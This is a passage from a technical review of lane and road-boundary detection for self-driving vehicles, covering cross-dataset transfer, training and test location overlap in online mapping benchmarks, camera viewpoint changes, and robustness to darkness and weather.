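The solution was to keep the original detector and add a branch for each new dataset. The branches share the backbone, but each has its own head and neck (the layers that combine fine and coarse image features). A separate network, the router, selects the branch for each image. It learns to place images from the same dataset close together in an abstract space and images from different datasets far apart. In use, it assigns a new image to the dataset whose average position is nearest.

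With the smallest of the three backbones tested, the branched network's F1 stayed at 79.1 on CULane and reached 76.6 on CurveLanes and 86.6 on taxiways. Three complete networks would have scored 79.1, 79.0 and 92.8 on the same datasets, but the branched network needed 41% as many parameters. The router chose the correct dataset for at least 99.6% of the test images from each one and added 0.31 milliseconds per image.

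This solves the problem of forgetting, but it doesn't help much with new roads. An image from a country that none of the datasets cover would still go to the nearest branch, and the router's accuracy on familiar datasets doesn't show whether that branch would work. Each new dataset also needs its own branch and labels. Another option is to train on several datasets together from the start. *BEVal* (Diaz-Zapata, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that this improved the segmentation of bird's-eye views compared with training on one dataset.

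The router's accuracy also shows that the visible difference between two datasets predicts little about transfer. Its error in telling CULane from CurveLanes was 0.3% to 0.4%, which corresponds to a divergence of about 1.99 out of a possible 2 by Ben-David and colleagues' estimate. Yet CLRNet kept more than 80% of its F1 when trained on either dataset and tested on the other.

### Estimating accuracy without target labels

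If the difference between images is a poor predictor, engineers need another way to tell, before they label images from a new area, whether a detector will work there. In *LanePerf*, Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to estimate a detector's F1 score from unlabelled images.

LanePerf takes input from a pretrained image encoder, which summarises the whole scene, including light and weather, and from CLRNet, which supplies a list of numbers for each line it finds. LanePerf processes each line separately and averages the results, so it can handle any number of lines. If CLRNet finds none, LanePerf inserts a learned default, because the image may have no lines or CLRNet may have missed them. A final set of layers turns the combined information into a predicted F1. Wu and colleagues trained these layers on labelled source recordings that CLRNet had not seen in training,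 then applied them to the target without labels.

The researchers considered testing across datasets but decided against it because the annotation styles differed too much for consistent comparison. They instead used OpenLane, which records the scene, weather and time of day. The table shows CLRNet's actual F1 when trained on one condition and tested on others.

| Training condition | F1 on held-back images of that condition | F1 on other conditions |
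|---|---|---|
| Residential areas | 60 | Highway 60, suburbs 57, urban 41, parking lot 37 |
| Clear weather | 61 | Fog 63, cloud 55, overcast 54, rain 47 |
| Daytime | 63 | Night 61, dawn or dusk 56 |

LanePerf's estimate for a single recording of about 200 frames was wrong by an average of 11.7 points, compared with 13.0 for the simplest alternative, which uses CLRNet's average confidence as the estimate. An error of 11.7 points is larger than seven of the ten changes in the table, so one estimate can't reliably reveal a moderate loss. LanePerf was better at ranking recordings, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between estimated and actual F1 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation), so it could help an engineer choose which recordings to label first.

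LanePerf's errors were largest in parking lots, at 18.8 points on average. On highways and at night, plain confidence had a smaller error than LanePerf, and on highways LanePerf also ranked recordings slightly worse than all five alternatives. Wu and colleagues suggest that darkness makes it hard to extract useful information about the scene. More generally, LanePerf learns the link between images and accuracy from source recordings, and that link may not hold in conditions new to the detector, where engineers most need the estimate.

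### Separating missing variety from other differences

CLRNet lost 2 points at night in OpenLane, but 75 points at night when trained on TuSimple and tested on CULane. The labelling rules stayed the same within OpenLane, while the switch to CULane changed the labels, cameras and roads as well as the light. It is therefore risky to read a cross-dataset score as a measure of missing variety in the training images, although the two results are not a controlled comparison because OpenLane's night images may be easier.

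A detector can score lower on a new dataset simply because that dataset labels more lines per image. CULane labels at most four lines per image, and CurveLanes labels up to 14. If a detector trained to expect four lines perfectly finds four of the seven labelled in an image, its precision is 100%, but its recall is 57% and its F1 is 73%. CondLaneNet shows this pattern when trained on CULane and tested on CurveLanes, with a precision of 82% and a recall of 39%. The four-line limit is unlikely to explain all the missed lines, because CurveLanes averages only about 4.5 lines per image.

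The fine-tuning experiments also suggest that differences in labelling rules explain some of the errors across datasets. When Khan and colleagues adjusted only 1,315 numbers in the head, which mainly affect how confident the detector must be before it reports a line, they got about two fifths of the improvement on CurveLanes that came from training the whole network. This adjustment didn't teach the detector any new image features. After full fine-tuning, precision on CULane fell by 18 points and recall by only 6. Part of the apparent forgetting may therefore be the detector reporting lines that are labelled in CurveLanes but not in CULane.

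A detector can lose points for a correct detection if the test dataset's labels are incomplete. *HG-Lane* (2026), a paper on lane images in bad weather and light, includes a case where a detector found a real line at the far left of the road, which the test counts as false because CULane leaves it unlabelled. CULane also labels no lanes at crossroads, where CLRNet produced 6,730 false lines after training on CurveLanes, compared with 1,239 after training on CULane.

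Annotators may also trace the same line in slightly different places. On CULane's 30-pixel lines, a constant offset of 12 pixels gives an IoU of 18/42, or 0.43, so every line would fail at the standard threshold but pass at the looser threshold of 0.3. This doesn't seem to be the main problem between CULane and CurveLanes, because CLRNet's gap was larger at the looser threshold (15.7 points) than at the standard one (13.8 points).

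A change of camera setup can also make a detector less accurate on a new dataset. In *GenMapping*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied transfer from nuScenes to Argoverse, two datasets used to build bird's-eye-view maps. They argue that a network learns to judge distance for one camera setup and then misplaces lines when the setup changes. Their system first projects the images onto the ground using the known camera position, and they report a 12.1% improvement in mAP across datasets. The system also adds map data and augmentation, so the projection may not account for all of the improvement.

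Scoring only what both datasets label removes some of these differences. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) scored object detectors only on the classes that each pair of datasets shared, and accuracy still dropped sharply. The equivalent for lanes would be to score only the two lines beside the vehicle, with the same matching rule and the same tolerance relative to image width.

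A more complete test would have annotators relabel a few hundred target images by the source's rules. Let $F_S$ be the F1 of the detector trained on the source and $F_T$ that of the detector trained on the target, both on target images, with the labelling rules in brackets. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$F_T(L_T)-F_S(L_T)=\underbrace{F_S(L_S)-F_S(L_T)}_{\text{labelling}}+\underbrace{F_T(L_T)-F_S(L_S)}_{\text{everything else}}$$

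Suppose the target-trained detector scores 78 and the source-trained one scores 23, which rises to 40 on the relabelled images. Differences in labelling then account for 17 points of the 55-point gap. This split is only approximate, because one set of labelling rules may be easier to satisfy than the other.

To estimate the camera's share of the other 38 points, an engineer could warp the target images to match the source camera's height, angle and field of view, then score the detector again. Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind performed much worse when the estimated projection was inaccurate. Measuring the effect of a missing condition requires changing the training set. For night driving, the engineer would replace some of the source's daytime images with night images taken by the same camera and labeled by the same annotators, keep the total number of images constant,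 and measure how much of the lost night score returns.

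## Testing on places absent from the training set

Moving a detector to another dataset usually changes the cameras and labelling rules as well as the roads. Researchers can avoid most of the camera and labelling changes by splitting a single dataset by location, then training a model on some streets and testing it on others. Most experiments of this kind come from online mapping, where researchers score road edges separately.

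### How online mapping works

An online mapping model draws a bird's-eye-view map of road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings as the vehicle drives, instead of loading a map made in advance. The map usually covers 60 m along the direction of travel and 30 m across it.

Most models extract features from each camera image and transfer them to a grid on the ground, a step called lifting. Some project each grid cell into the images and collect the features found there. Others estimate the distance to each pixel and place its features at that distance. A decoder then turns the grid into lines, giving each one a class and a sequence of points.

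The training labels come from a detailed map that the dataset's makers prepared beforehand. Software cuts out the part of the map around the vehicle's recorded position, so the labels can include road edges behind lorries or buildings that no camera could see at that moment. The training loss rises when the model leaves these edges out.

### Training and test images from the same streets

The two main datasets for this task are nuScenes and Argoverse 2. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured how often the training and test samples in these datasets came from the same places. A sample is the set of images the cameras took at one moment.

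| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | Boston and Singapore | Six US cities |
| Area covered | About 5 km² | About 17 km² |
| Training samples | 28,000 | 110,000 |
| Validation samples within 5 m of a training sample | 79.4% | 45.0% |
| Test samples within 5 m of a training sample | 85.5% | 41.9% |

The overlap arose because both datasets were intended mainly for detecting and tracking vehicles and pedestrians. Their makers kept each recording in one set but let different recordings of the same street fall into different sets. This matters little for moving objects, but road edges stay in place between drives, so the same edge can appear in both training and test images.

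When training and test locations overlap, a model can recognise a place from its buildings or traffic signs and reproduce the map it learned there. Lilja and colleagues show this in MapTR, a model that uses only the current images. After training on the original split, MapTR drew a side branch to a parallel road that was not visible in any camera image, and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. It drew neither when they trained it on a split without the overlap.

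A model may infer a line in a hidden area from the width of the road or from regular labelling habits, so a correct line there doesn't prove memorisation. Lilja and colleagues make this point about a lane divider in another example. The side branch is stronger evidence of memorisation because nothing visible indicated it. Additional inputs can make models rely more on recognising places. *SDTagNet* (2025) found that giving models an ordinary navigation map made this kind of overfitting worse when the training and test places overlapped.

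### Scores on new streets

Lilja and colleagues drew new splits by hand so that the training, validation and test locations did not overlap. Each set included parts of every city and had similar proportions of residential, commercial and industrial areas. In nuScenes, they also balanced weather and time of day. The validation and test streets therefore differed from the training streets in location but not much in general conditions.

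The test score of MapTRv2, a widely used successor to MapTR, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Across the models tested, the average loss was more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2. About 1% of the nuScenes test samples were still within 5 m of a training sample, near the borders between regions. Removing every test sample within 60 m of a training sample lowered MapTRv2's score only from 26.2 to 25.8. Changing the learning rate and weight decay, two settings that affect overfitting, also made little difference.

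*MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports MapTRv2's validation scores for each class. The scores for the original split come from MapTRv2's developers, but Zheng and colleagues retrained the model to get the scores for the new streets.

| MapTRv2, validation AP | nuScenes, original split | nuScenes, new streets | Argoverse 2, original split | Argoverse 2, new streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
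| Road boundary | 62.4 | 32.6 | 67.1 | 51.3 |
| Lane divider | 62.4 | 20.9 | 72.1 | 58.4 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 59.8 | 26.5 | 62.9 | 49.7 |
| Average (mAP) | 61.5 | 26.7 | 67.4 | 53.1 |

In new places, the road-boundary score fell by about half on nuScenes and a quarter on Argoverse 2. It fell less than the lane-divider score on nuScenes but slightly more on Argoverse 2, so neither class is generally easier to detect in new places. The score also depends on which streets are used for testing. On Lilja and colleagues' test streets in nuScenes, the road-boundary score was 40.5, about 8 points higher than on the validation streets.

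### Is the place new, or only the shape of the road?

Streets far from the training set may also have unusual layouts, which would make them harder even for a model that had memorised nothing. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, separated the effect of unusual layouts from that of memorisation. They compared map lines using the discrete Fréchet distance, which, unlike the Chamfer distance, takes the order of the points into account. It is the largest gap between paired points when the points of two lines are paired in order, from one end to the other, in the way that makes that gap as small as possible.

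For each validation sample, Hubbertz and colleagues found the most similar road layout in the training set. They then selected two groups of samples, one within 5 m of a training sample and one farther away, so that both had the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar layouts. With *M* for the median distance between predicted and true lines, the score for place memorisation is

$$O_{\text{loc}}=\frac{M_{\text{far}}-M_{\text{close}}}{M_{\text{close}}}$$

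A model with a median error of 2.0 m near its training positions and 2.5 m elsewhere would score 25%. MapTRv2 scored 25% on nuScenes and 7% on Argoverse 2. The four models tested ranged from 24% to 57% on nuScenes and from 7% to 22% on Argoverse 2. New places were therefore harder even when their road layouts were equally familiar.

On the original nuScenes split, a sample's error correlated more strongly with how unfamiliar its layout was (0.57) than with its distance from the training set (0.38). Some of the drop in accuracy on new streets therefore comes from failing to draw unfamiliar shapes. Training on a wider range of road layouts might reduce it.

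### Scores in new cities

Lilja and colleagues also trained models on some cities and tested them on others. In nuScenes the separation was only partial, because every training set included Boston and part of Singapore, and the test set was another part of Singapore. MapTRv2 scored 27.9 and 27.0 on road boundaries in the two versions of this test.

The Argoverse 2 test used cities that were entirely absent from training:

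| Training cities | Test cities | Training samples | MapTRv2, road boundaries | StreamMapNet, road boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami and Pittsburgh | The other four | 110,000 | 41.9 | 43.3 |
| Miami and the other four | Pittsburgh | 101,000 | 50.9 | 52.5 |
| Pittsburgh and the other four | Miami | 101,000 | 48.6 | 50.1 |

MapTRv2 averages 47.1 over the three tests, compared with 51.3 on new validation streets in familiar cities. This drop of about 4 points in a new American city is much smaller than the drop of about 16 points from familiar streets to new ones in the same cities.

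The models trained on only two cities scored lowest, although they had the most training samples. The other two models in the experiment showed the same pattern. This would be expected if the variety of cities mattered more than the number of images, but the test cities also differed, and the four smaller ones may be harder. None of these experiments varied the number of cities while keeping the number of images and the test streets fixed. With Argoverse 2, one could do this by training on 20,000 samples from one, two or four cities and testing every model on the same two remaining cities.

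Detectors lose far more accuracy when tested on a different dataset than when tested on a new city within the same dataset. Li and colleagues report that HDMapNet's average IoU fell from 35.3 on nuScenes to 3.7 on Argoverse. The average IoU of their model, GenMapping, which they designed to cope with different camera setups, fell from 40.4 to 10.1. MapTRv2 kept much of its score in unfamiliar American cities, so a new city alone is unlikely to explain losses this large.

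### Four times as many images of the same streets

In the most informative experiment on variety and volume, Lilja and colleagues varied how densely they sampled the same recordings. Models for nuScenes normally train on two samples per second. The recordings contain more images, and the vehicle's position is known for all of them, so the team could use the existing map to label four times as many samples. For Argoverse 2, they kept only every fourth sample. They trained MapTRv2 for a similar number of steps at both densities.

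On the original nuScenes split, the denser sampling raised mAP by up to 24.9 points. On the disjoint split, it raised mAP by at most 0.7. The road-boundary scores on the validation sets show the same contrast:

| Road-boundary AP | Fewer samples | Four times as many | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, original split | 63.7 | 84.4 | +20.7 |
| nuScenes, new streets | 32.6 | 34.1 | +1.5 |
| Argoverse 2, original split | 63.6 | 67.0 | +3.4 |
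| Argoverse 2, new streets | 48.2 | 51.3 | +3.1 |

A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 5 m between images taken twice a second, but only 1.25 m between images taken eight times a second. The denser set therefore usually contains an image from almost exactly where a later drive passed. This helps a detector recall a memorised map but gives it few new road edges to learn from.

Adding images from new places improved detection more per image than adding images from familiar streets. In another experiment, Lilja and colleagues added the validation regions to the training set and tested on the remaining streets. For nuScenes, this added about 6,000 samples and raised MapTRv2's mAP from 26.2 to 28.7 and its road-boundary score from 40.5 to 42.1. Adding about 84,000 samples from streets already in the training set had raised the road-boundary score by a similar amount, 1.5 points. These gains suggest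 that it takes many more images of familiar streets to produce the same improvement. The exact ratio is uncertain because the gains are small and were measured on different held-out streets.

The new places also had as much effect as an important design choice, the lifting method. For MapTR on nuScenes, they raised mAP by 1.9 points, while switching from the worst to the best of three lifting methods raised it by 2.0. On Argoverse 2, the new places raised mAP by 1.4 points, twice the largest difference between lifting methods (0.7 points).

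The density experiment gives less support for this view on Argoverse 2, where denser sampling helped almost as much on new streets as on familiar ones. More images of the same places can therefore still improve a model's performance on new streets. That improvement was much smaller on nuScenes, and it did not come close to eliminating the drop in performance on new streets in either dataset.

### Why Argoverse 2 transfers better

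Argoverse 2 has about four times as many training samples as nuScenes, over three times the area and three times as many cities. Lilja and colleagues concluded that nuScenes was too small for training current online mapping models. Their experiment with fewer samples lets readers check whether the number of images was the reason.

Keeping every fourth sample leaves Argoverse 2 with about 27,500, roughly as many as nuScenes. With these training sets, MapTRv2 scored 48.2 for road boundaries on new streets in Argoverse 2 and 32.6 in nuScenes. The number of images therefore can't explain most of the difference. Argoverse 2's wider range of places is a plausible explanation, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the datasets also have different cameras, maps and test streets. Argoverse 2 comes entirely from the United States, while nuScenes combines right-hand traffic in Boston with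 left-hand traffic in Singapore, so a model trained on it has fewer examples of each.

The difference in area may also overstate the difference in variety. When Lilja and colleagues divided the ground into cells 60 m wide, Argoverse 2 had samples in only 1.7 times as many cells as nuScenes. Many of its samples are therefore close together, and they were surprised that models trained on it did so well. They suggested that the overlapping samples might act as natural augmentation by showing the same road from slightly different positions, much like Pomerleau's shifted copies of camera images.

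Keeping only every fourth Argoverse 2 sample, which reduces the overlap between samples, lowered the road-boundary score on new streets by 3.1 points and left a gap of 15.6 points. Overlapping samples may therefore help a little, but they don't explain why Argoverse 2 transfers so much better.

### Removing similar scenes

To test the value of repeated road layouts, Hubbertz and colleagues grouped training samples with similar map lines and kept only one sample from each group. A stricter threshold grouped only near-identical layouts, while a looser one also grouped layouts that differed by several metres. The table shows MapTRv2's mAP on two disjoint splits of each dataset, one from Lilja and colleagues and the other from *StreamMapNet*.

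| Dataset and split | All samples | Similar layouts merged | More layouts merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, Lilja and colleagues | 25.0 | 25.1 (43% kept) | 23.6 (20% kept) |
| nuScenes, *StreamMapNet* | 28.5 | 28.2 (46% kept) | 25.6 (22% kept) |
| Argoverse 2, Lilja and colleagues | 49.5 | 49.8 (62% kept) | 46.9 (30% kept) |
| Argoverse 2, *StreamMapNet* | 57.6 | 56.8 (64% kept) | 54.1 (31% kept) |

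Removing between a third and more than half of the samples changed the score by less than a point. Removing 70% to 80% lowered it by 1 to 4 points. The largest improvement from pruning was on Lilja and colleagues' nuScenes split, where keeping 59% of the samples raised mAP from 25.0 to 26.5. The removed images had contributed little, but this doesn't show that the selection method was responsible, because removing the same number at random might have had a similar effect.

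Hubbertz and colleagues compared their subsets with random ones of equal size, but only on the original splits, where training and test places overlap. With 76% of the nuScenes samples, the varied subset scored 61.5 and the random one 59.4. With half the samples, the two were level. With about 9% of the Argoverse 2 samples, the varied subset scored 45.7 and the random one 57.2. Heavy pruning makes rare layouts as common in training as ordinary ones, which may lower scores when most test streets are ordinary.

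Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing variety with the number of images held constant, but it measures variety by the shape of the map. Two samples of the same street, one by day and one at night, have identical map lines and count as duplicates. So do two straight roads of the same width, even if one has kerbs and the other has gravel verges. The selection method could therefore remove the kinds of variety that matter most for recognising a road edge.

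### Progress on new streets up to 2026

Better models have raised scores greatly on the original splits, but much less on new streets. Zheng and colleagues built MapLightning, which replaces the grid on the ground with about 1,200 learned summaries of the camera images. For comparison, they retrained several earlier models on Lilja and colleagues' splits. The table shows AP for road boundaries alone, with cameras as the only input.

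| Model | nuScenes, original split | nuScenes, new streets | Argoverse 2, original split | Argoverse 2, new streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2 | 62.4 | 32.6 | 67.1 | 51.3 |
| MapTracker | 74.1 | 31.1 | 73.7 | 48.8 |
| DAMap | 65.1 | 35.9 | 70.2 | 49.2 |
| MapLightning | 79.5 | 36.7 | 75.3 | 57.9 |

MapTracker scored about 12 points higher than MapTRv2 on the original nuScenes split but slightly lower on new streets. MapLightning scored 17 points higher than MapTRv2 on the original split and 4 points higher on new streets. On Argoverse 2, MapLightning kept most of its improvement on new streets. It combines the current images with images from three earlier moments, which can show an edge before a vehicle hides it. With only the current images, its road-boundary score on new nuScenes streets was 32.2, about the same as MapTRv2's. With the earlier images, its overall mAP on new streets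 was 35.3 on nuScenes and 63.3 on Argoverse 2.

Many researchers instead use the disjoint split from *StreamMapNet*, where scores tend to be higher. MapTRv2's road-boundary score on nuScenes is 46.1 on that split, according to *Unveiling the Hidden* (2024), compared with 32.6 on Lilja and colleagues' split, so results from the two splits are not comparable. The best camera-only model that *MambaMap* (2025) lists for comparison on the *StreamMapNet* split scored 43.6 for road boundaries, and MapLightning reached 51.7.

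Other sources of information have improved road-edge detection more than new camera models have. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined camera images with stored satellite images and scored 58.7 on road boundaries on the same nuScenes split. The satellite images show the layout of the new street, so the model needs to infer less from the cameras. With a laser scanner, DAMap scored 66.1 and MapTRv2 61.7. MapTRv2's mAP stayed at 36.6 with the scanner, because the large gain on road boundaries offset a loss on pedestrian crossings.

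## Experiments that change the camera, the light, the markings or the surface

A street in a new city differs from those in the training images in paving, markings and light at once, so when a detector scores lower there, researchers can't tell which difference caused it. Some have therefore changed one condition at a time, often in a simulator, which can render the same street again with the camera tilted or with a shadow across the lane.

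If researchers change only the test images, they can't tell a gap in the training set from the difficulty of the new images themselves. To separate the two, they need a second model whose training images include the new condition. Let $A_0$ be the ordinary model's score on unaltered images, $A_1$ its score under the new condition, and $B_1$ the second model's score under that condition. The share of the loss that training recovers is

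$$R=\frac{B_1-A_1}{A_0-A_1}$$

Suppose a detector scores 80 by day and 40 at night. After an engineer replaces some of its daytime training images with night ones, it scores 70 at night. *R* is then 30/40, or 75%, so the lack of night images explains at least 30 of the 40 lost points. The other 10 may be lost because night scenes are harder, or because there are still too few night images.

### Why a small tilt moves the edge

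A level camera at height *h* with focal length *f* records a point on flat ground, *d* ahead and *x* to the side, at *fh/d* pixels below the horizon. Suppose the camera tilts down by a small angle δ, in radians, while the software still assumes that it is level. Everything in the image moves up by about *fδ* pixels. The point is now closer to the assumed horizon, so the software places it too far away, at

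$$d'=\frac{h}{h/d-\delta}$$

It also stretches the sideways distance by the same factor, *d'/d*. A straight road edge that runs *x* metres to the side of the camera therefore appears, at a distance *d'* ahead, to be at

$$x'=x\left(1+\frac{\delta\,d'}{h}\right)$$

For example, a camera might be 1.5 m above the road, with the edge 3 m to the side and a downward tilt of 1° (0.0175 radians). At 30 m ahead, the software puts the edge at 3 × (1 + 0.0175 × 30/1.5) = 4.05 m, more than a metre too far out. At 10 m the error is only 35 cm, so the road seems to widen with distance. An upward tilt of 1° makes the road seem to narrow instead, putting the edge at 1.95 m at 30 m ahead. With an upward tilt of 5°, the two sides would appear to meet about 17 m ahead.

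An error in height shifts the edge by the same proportion at every distance. If the camera is at 1.7 m and the software assumes 1.5 m, an edge at 3 m appears at 3 × 1.5/1.7 = 2.65 m. Software that receives the correct angle and height can avoid both errors. A network trained to judge distance from one camera's images may make both errors with a different camera, because the first camera's angle and height are built into its weights.

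### Tests with a moved camera

In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) measured how moving the camera affects trained networks. Their models mark the ground that other vehicles cover in a bird's-eye view, so the scores are for vehicles, not road edges.

The first experiment used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and changed only the camera. Two models were trained on 25,000 images from one front camera and tested on 5,000 images from each of many other positions. One model, Lift Splat Shoot, uses the camera's known position to place image features on the ground geometrically. The other, Cross View Transformers (CVT), receives the position as extra numbers and has to learn how to use them. Both lost accuracy quickly as the camera changed, and CVT's IoU fell by 17 points when the pitch changed by 10°. Changes in height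 affected Lift Splat Shoot less than the other changes did, because the model adds up the features at all heights above each patch of ground.

CVT learned to ignore the numbers for the camera's position because they were identical in every simulated training image, so using them could not reduce its errors. When Klinghoffer and colleagues later trained CVT on real recordings, where small calibration errors made the numbers vary slightly, it learned to use them.

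In the second experiment, they trained CVT on 30,000 real images from one camera position and tested it on simulated images from seven positions. They then replaced a quarter, a half or all of the training images with versions that showed the same scenes from the new position. To make these, a network estimated the distance to every part of a photograph, and software built a surface from those distances and rendered it from the new position. The table gives IoU as a percentage. With the camera in its original position, the ordinary model scored 17.0.

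| Change to the camera | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, with the old camera position as input | Training with re-rendered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch −10° | 1.4 | 7.8 | 16.5 |
| Pitch −5° | 3.7 | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| Pitch +5° | 1.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| 1.5 m along the vehicle | 1.7 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| 0.2 m higher | 9.4 | 17.5 | 17.7 |
| 0.8 m higher | 0.3 | 17.0 | 21.4 |

With ordinary training, scores fell by about 3 points per degree over the first 5° of pitch, and by nearly 8 points when the camera was raised 20 cm. Training with re-rendered images recovered at least 93% of the loss in every case. Since the number of images was constant, this is strong evidence that the missing viewpoints caused the loss. The results are slightly optimistic because Klinghoffer and colleagues reported the best of the three mixtures for each position. The best mixture always kept at least half of the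 original images, probably because re-rendering adds distortions.

For the middle column, the researchers gave the ordinary model the new images but the old camera position, which was wrong. Its average IoU over the six changes rose from 3.0 to 13.3, compared with 17.7 after training with re-rendered images, so about 70% of the improvement needed no new training images. CVT's training data had almost no variation in camera position, and the unfamiliar position values seem to have contributed more to its collapse than the unfamiliar images did.

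Raising the camera by 0.8 m did not lower the model's scores when it was given the old camera position, although by the geometry above it should have placed everything much too close. One likely reason is that most vehicles in the test scenes were far away. Raising the camera by 0.8 m shifts a point on the road by about 1° in the image if the point is 40 m away, but by more than 4° if it is 10 m away. A detector that has to find a kerb just ahead of the vehicle could therefore be more sensitive to camera height than this model was.

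Adding a second camera pitch to the training images also improved results at pitches absent from training, even in the opposite direction. In the supplement to *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, a model trained on the original pitch and on images re-rendered at +5° scored 14.4 at −5° and 14.7 at −10°, compared with 3.7 and 1.4 after ordinary training. Klinghoffer and colleagues also trained one model on the original view and three altered ones. It averaged 17.8 on positions outside its training set, about the same as the specialised models averaged on their own positions.

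### A camera on the car door

Lian, Huynh and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger change of view in *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection*. To check how well lane-keeping systems work, they mounted a camera on a car's door and pointed it down to measure the gap between the wheels and the lane marking. They tested two lane-marking detectors trained on CULane's dashboard images, Pan and colleagues' SCNN and the newer UFLDv2.

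They then altered 2,200 daytime CULane images to resemble the door camera's view. Software cropped each image to one part of the road, warped it to the new angle, replaced the recording car's bonnet with plausible road surface and pasted in the side of the test car. It cropped and warped the labels in the same way.

| Detector | Training images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | Original CULane | 62.1 | 17.2 | 26.9 |
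| SCNN | Cropped and altered images | 98.3 | 16.2 | 27.8 |
| SCNN | Altered images alone | 85.6 | 57.3 | 68.7 |
| UFLDv2 | Original CULane | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| UFLDv2 | Cropped images | 63.4 | 39.7 | 48.8 |
| UFLDv2 | Cropped and altered images | 79.9 | 54.9 | 65.1 |

Cropping alone gave UFLDv2 three quarters of its improvement. This detector describes a line by its position on preset rows and columns of the image, so it may depend heavily on where in the frame lines usually appear. For SCNN, adding cropped images to the altered ones removed nearly all the benefit, so the mix of images evidently mattered more than their number. SCNN then drew very few false lines but missed most of the real ones, which Lian and colleagues attribute to the cropped images matching the local roads poorly.

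This experiment changed the training set, so it supports the claim that the missing viewpoint caused much of the failure. However, the team matched the warp and the pasted bodywork to the test camera, so the result applies only to adapting a detector to a known camera. The 1,081 test images also came from a single seven-minute drive in daylight.

A more direct experiment would compare real photographs from many cameras with an equal number from one. Klinghoffer and colleagues used simulation because no public driving dataset had large differences in camera position. Pineiro Monteagudo, in a doctoral thesis on bird's-eye-view perception, likewise notes that mounting positions vary less in standard datasets than in recordings from Verizon Connect, which serves commercial vehicle fleets.

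### Darkened, foggy and snowy images

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested 33 models on altered copies of nuScenes images. Its benchmark, RoboBEV, has eight kinds of damage, each at three levels of severity. Four imitate excess brightness, darkness, fog and falling snow, and the other four imitate motion blur, coarse colour, failed cameras and lost frames. Most of the models detect objects such as vehicles and pedestrians. The only map-segmentation model, CVT, also marked vehicles, and its IoU fell from 34.8 on unaltered images to 27.5 in excess brightness, 24.7 in fog, 20.0 in darkness and 17.7 in snow.

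To compare object detectors, Xie and colleagues calculated a resilience rate, which is the average score at the three levels of severity divided by the score on unaltered images:

$$RR=\frac{S_1+S_2+S_3}{3\,S_{\text{clean}}}$$

The score *S* is the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines how many objects a model finds with how accurately it describes them. In darkness, the resilience rate ranged from 12% to 66% across the 22 camera-only detectors in the main comparison, and PETRv2, tested separately, reached 85%. Models that scored higher on ordinary images didn't always score higher on dark ones. Sparse4D scored 54.4 on unaltered images and DETR3D only 42.2, but with resilience rates of 46% and 66%, they scored about 25 and 28 on darkened images. All these models had trained on nuScenes, so differences in design and earlier training must explain much of the spread. Models that first estimate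 the distance to each pixel were generally more fragile, and their distance estimates were worst in darkness and snow.

The size of the change in the pixels poorly predicted how much scores fell. Motion blur barely changed the distribution of brightness values but lowered scores considerably, while excess brightness and fog changed the distribution more but lowered scores less. Blur removes sharp boundaries, so it would presumably also hurt a road-edge detector, though Xie and colleagues did not test one.

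Those tests altered only the evaluation images. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained five of the models with damaged images. Each pair of scores in the table below shows the result of ordinary training first, then the result of training with damaged images. *R* is the recovered share.

| Model | Unaltered images, ordinary training | Darkness | Recovered | Snow | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
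| BEVFormer | 51.7 | 25.2 → 36.4 | 42% | 18.6 → 38.1 | 59% |
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 27.9 → 36.2 | 58% | 19.1 → 38.3 | 83% |
| PETR | 45.5 | 23.1 → 37.1 | 63% | 26.3 → 38.5 | 63% |
| PETRv2 | 48.6 | 41.3 → 45.4 | 56% | 39.9 → 46.0 | 70% |
| BEVDet | 35.0 | 14.1 → 26.0 | 57% | 9.7 → 26.6 | 67% |

Training with damaged images recovered roughly half of the performance lost in darkness and two thirds of that lost in snow. It lowered scores on unaltered images by 2.9 points for PETR and 1.7 for BEVDet, and changed the other three models' scores by less than a point. Training with images from failed cameras helped little, because training can't restore a missing image.

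These conditions favour the method because the same software produced the damage in the training and test images. Artificial darkness lowers the brightness of a daytime photograph but doesn't add headlights, street lamps or their reflections on a wet road. The artificial snow falls through the air but doesn't cover the road edge.

### Training by day and testing at night

Xie and colleagues also used real night images. They trained FCOS3D, an object detector, on nuScenes recordings made by day, then tested it on other recordings made by day and at night. It scored 38.7 by day and 8.5 at night. Adding artificially damaged images to the training set raised the night score to 12.5 without lowering the daytime score. A version trained on dry-weather recordings scored 38.5 in dry weather and 32.0 in rain, and adding the damaged images raised the rain score to 33.0.

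The researchers report a 45.8% improvement at night, which is correct relative to the very low starting score, but this recovers only 13% of the loss. In rain, the share recovered is 15%. Training on artificially damaged images had recovered far more when the test images contained the same damage. The two experiments used different models, so the gap is only approximate, but it suggests that success on artificial darkness is weak evidence of success on real nights.

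The experiment doesn't show how much real night images would have helped, because it included no version trained on them. Some of the 30-point loss may come from scenes in which the camera records too little information. The day and night recordings may also differ in their streets and traffic.

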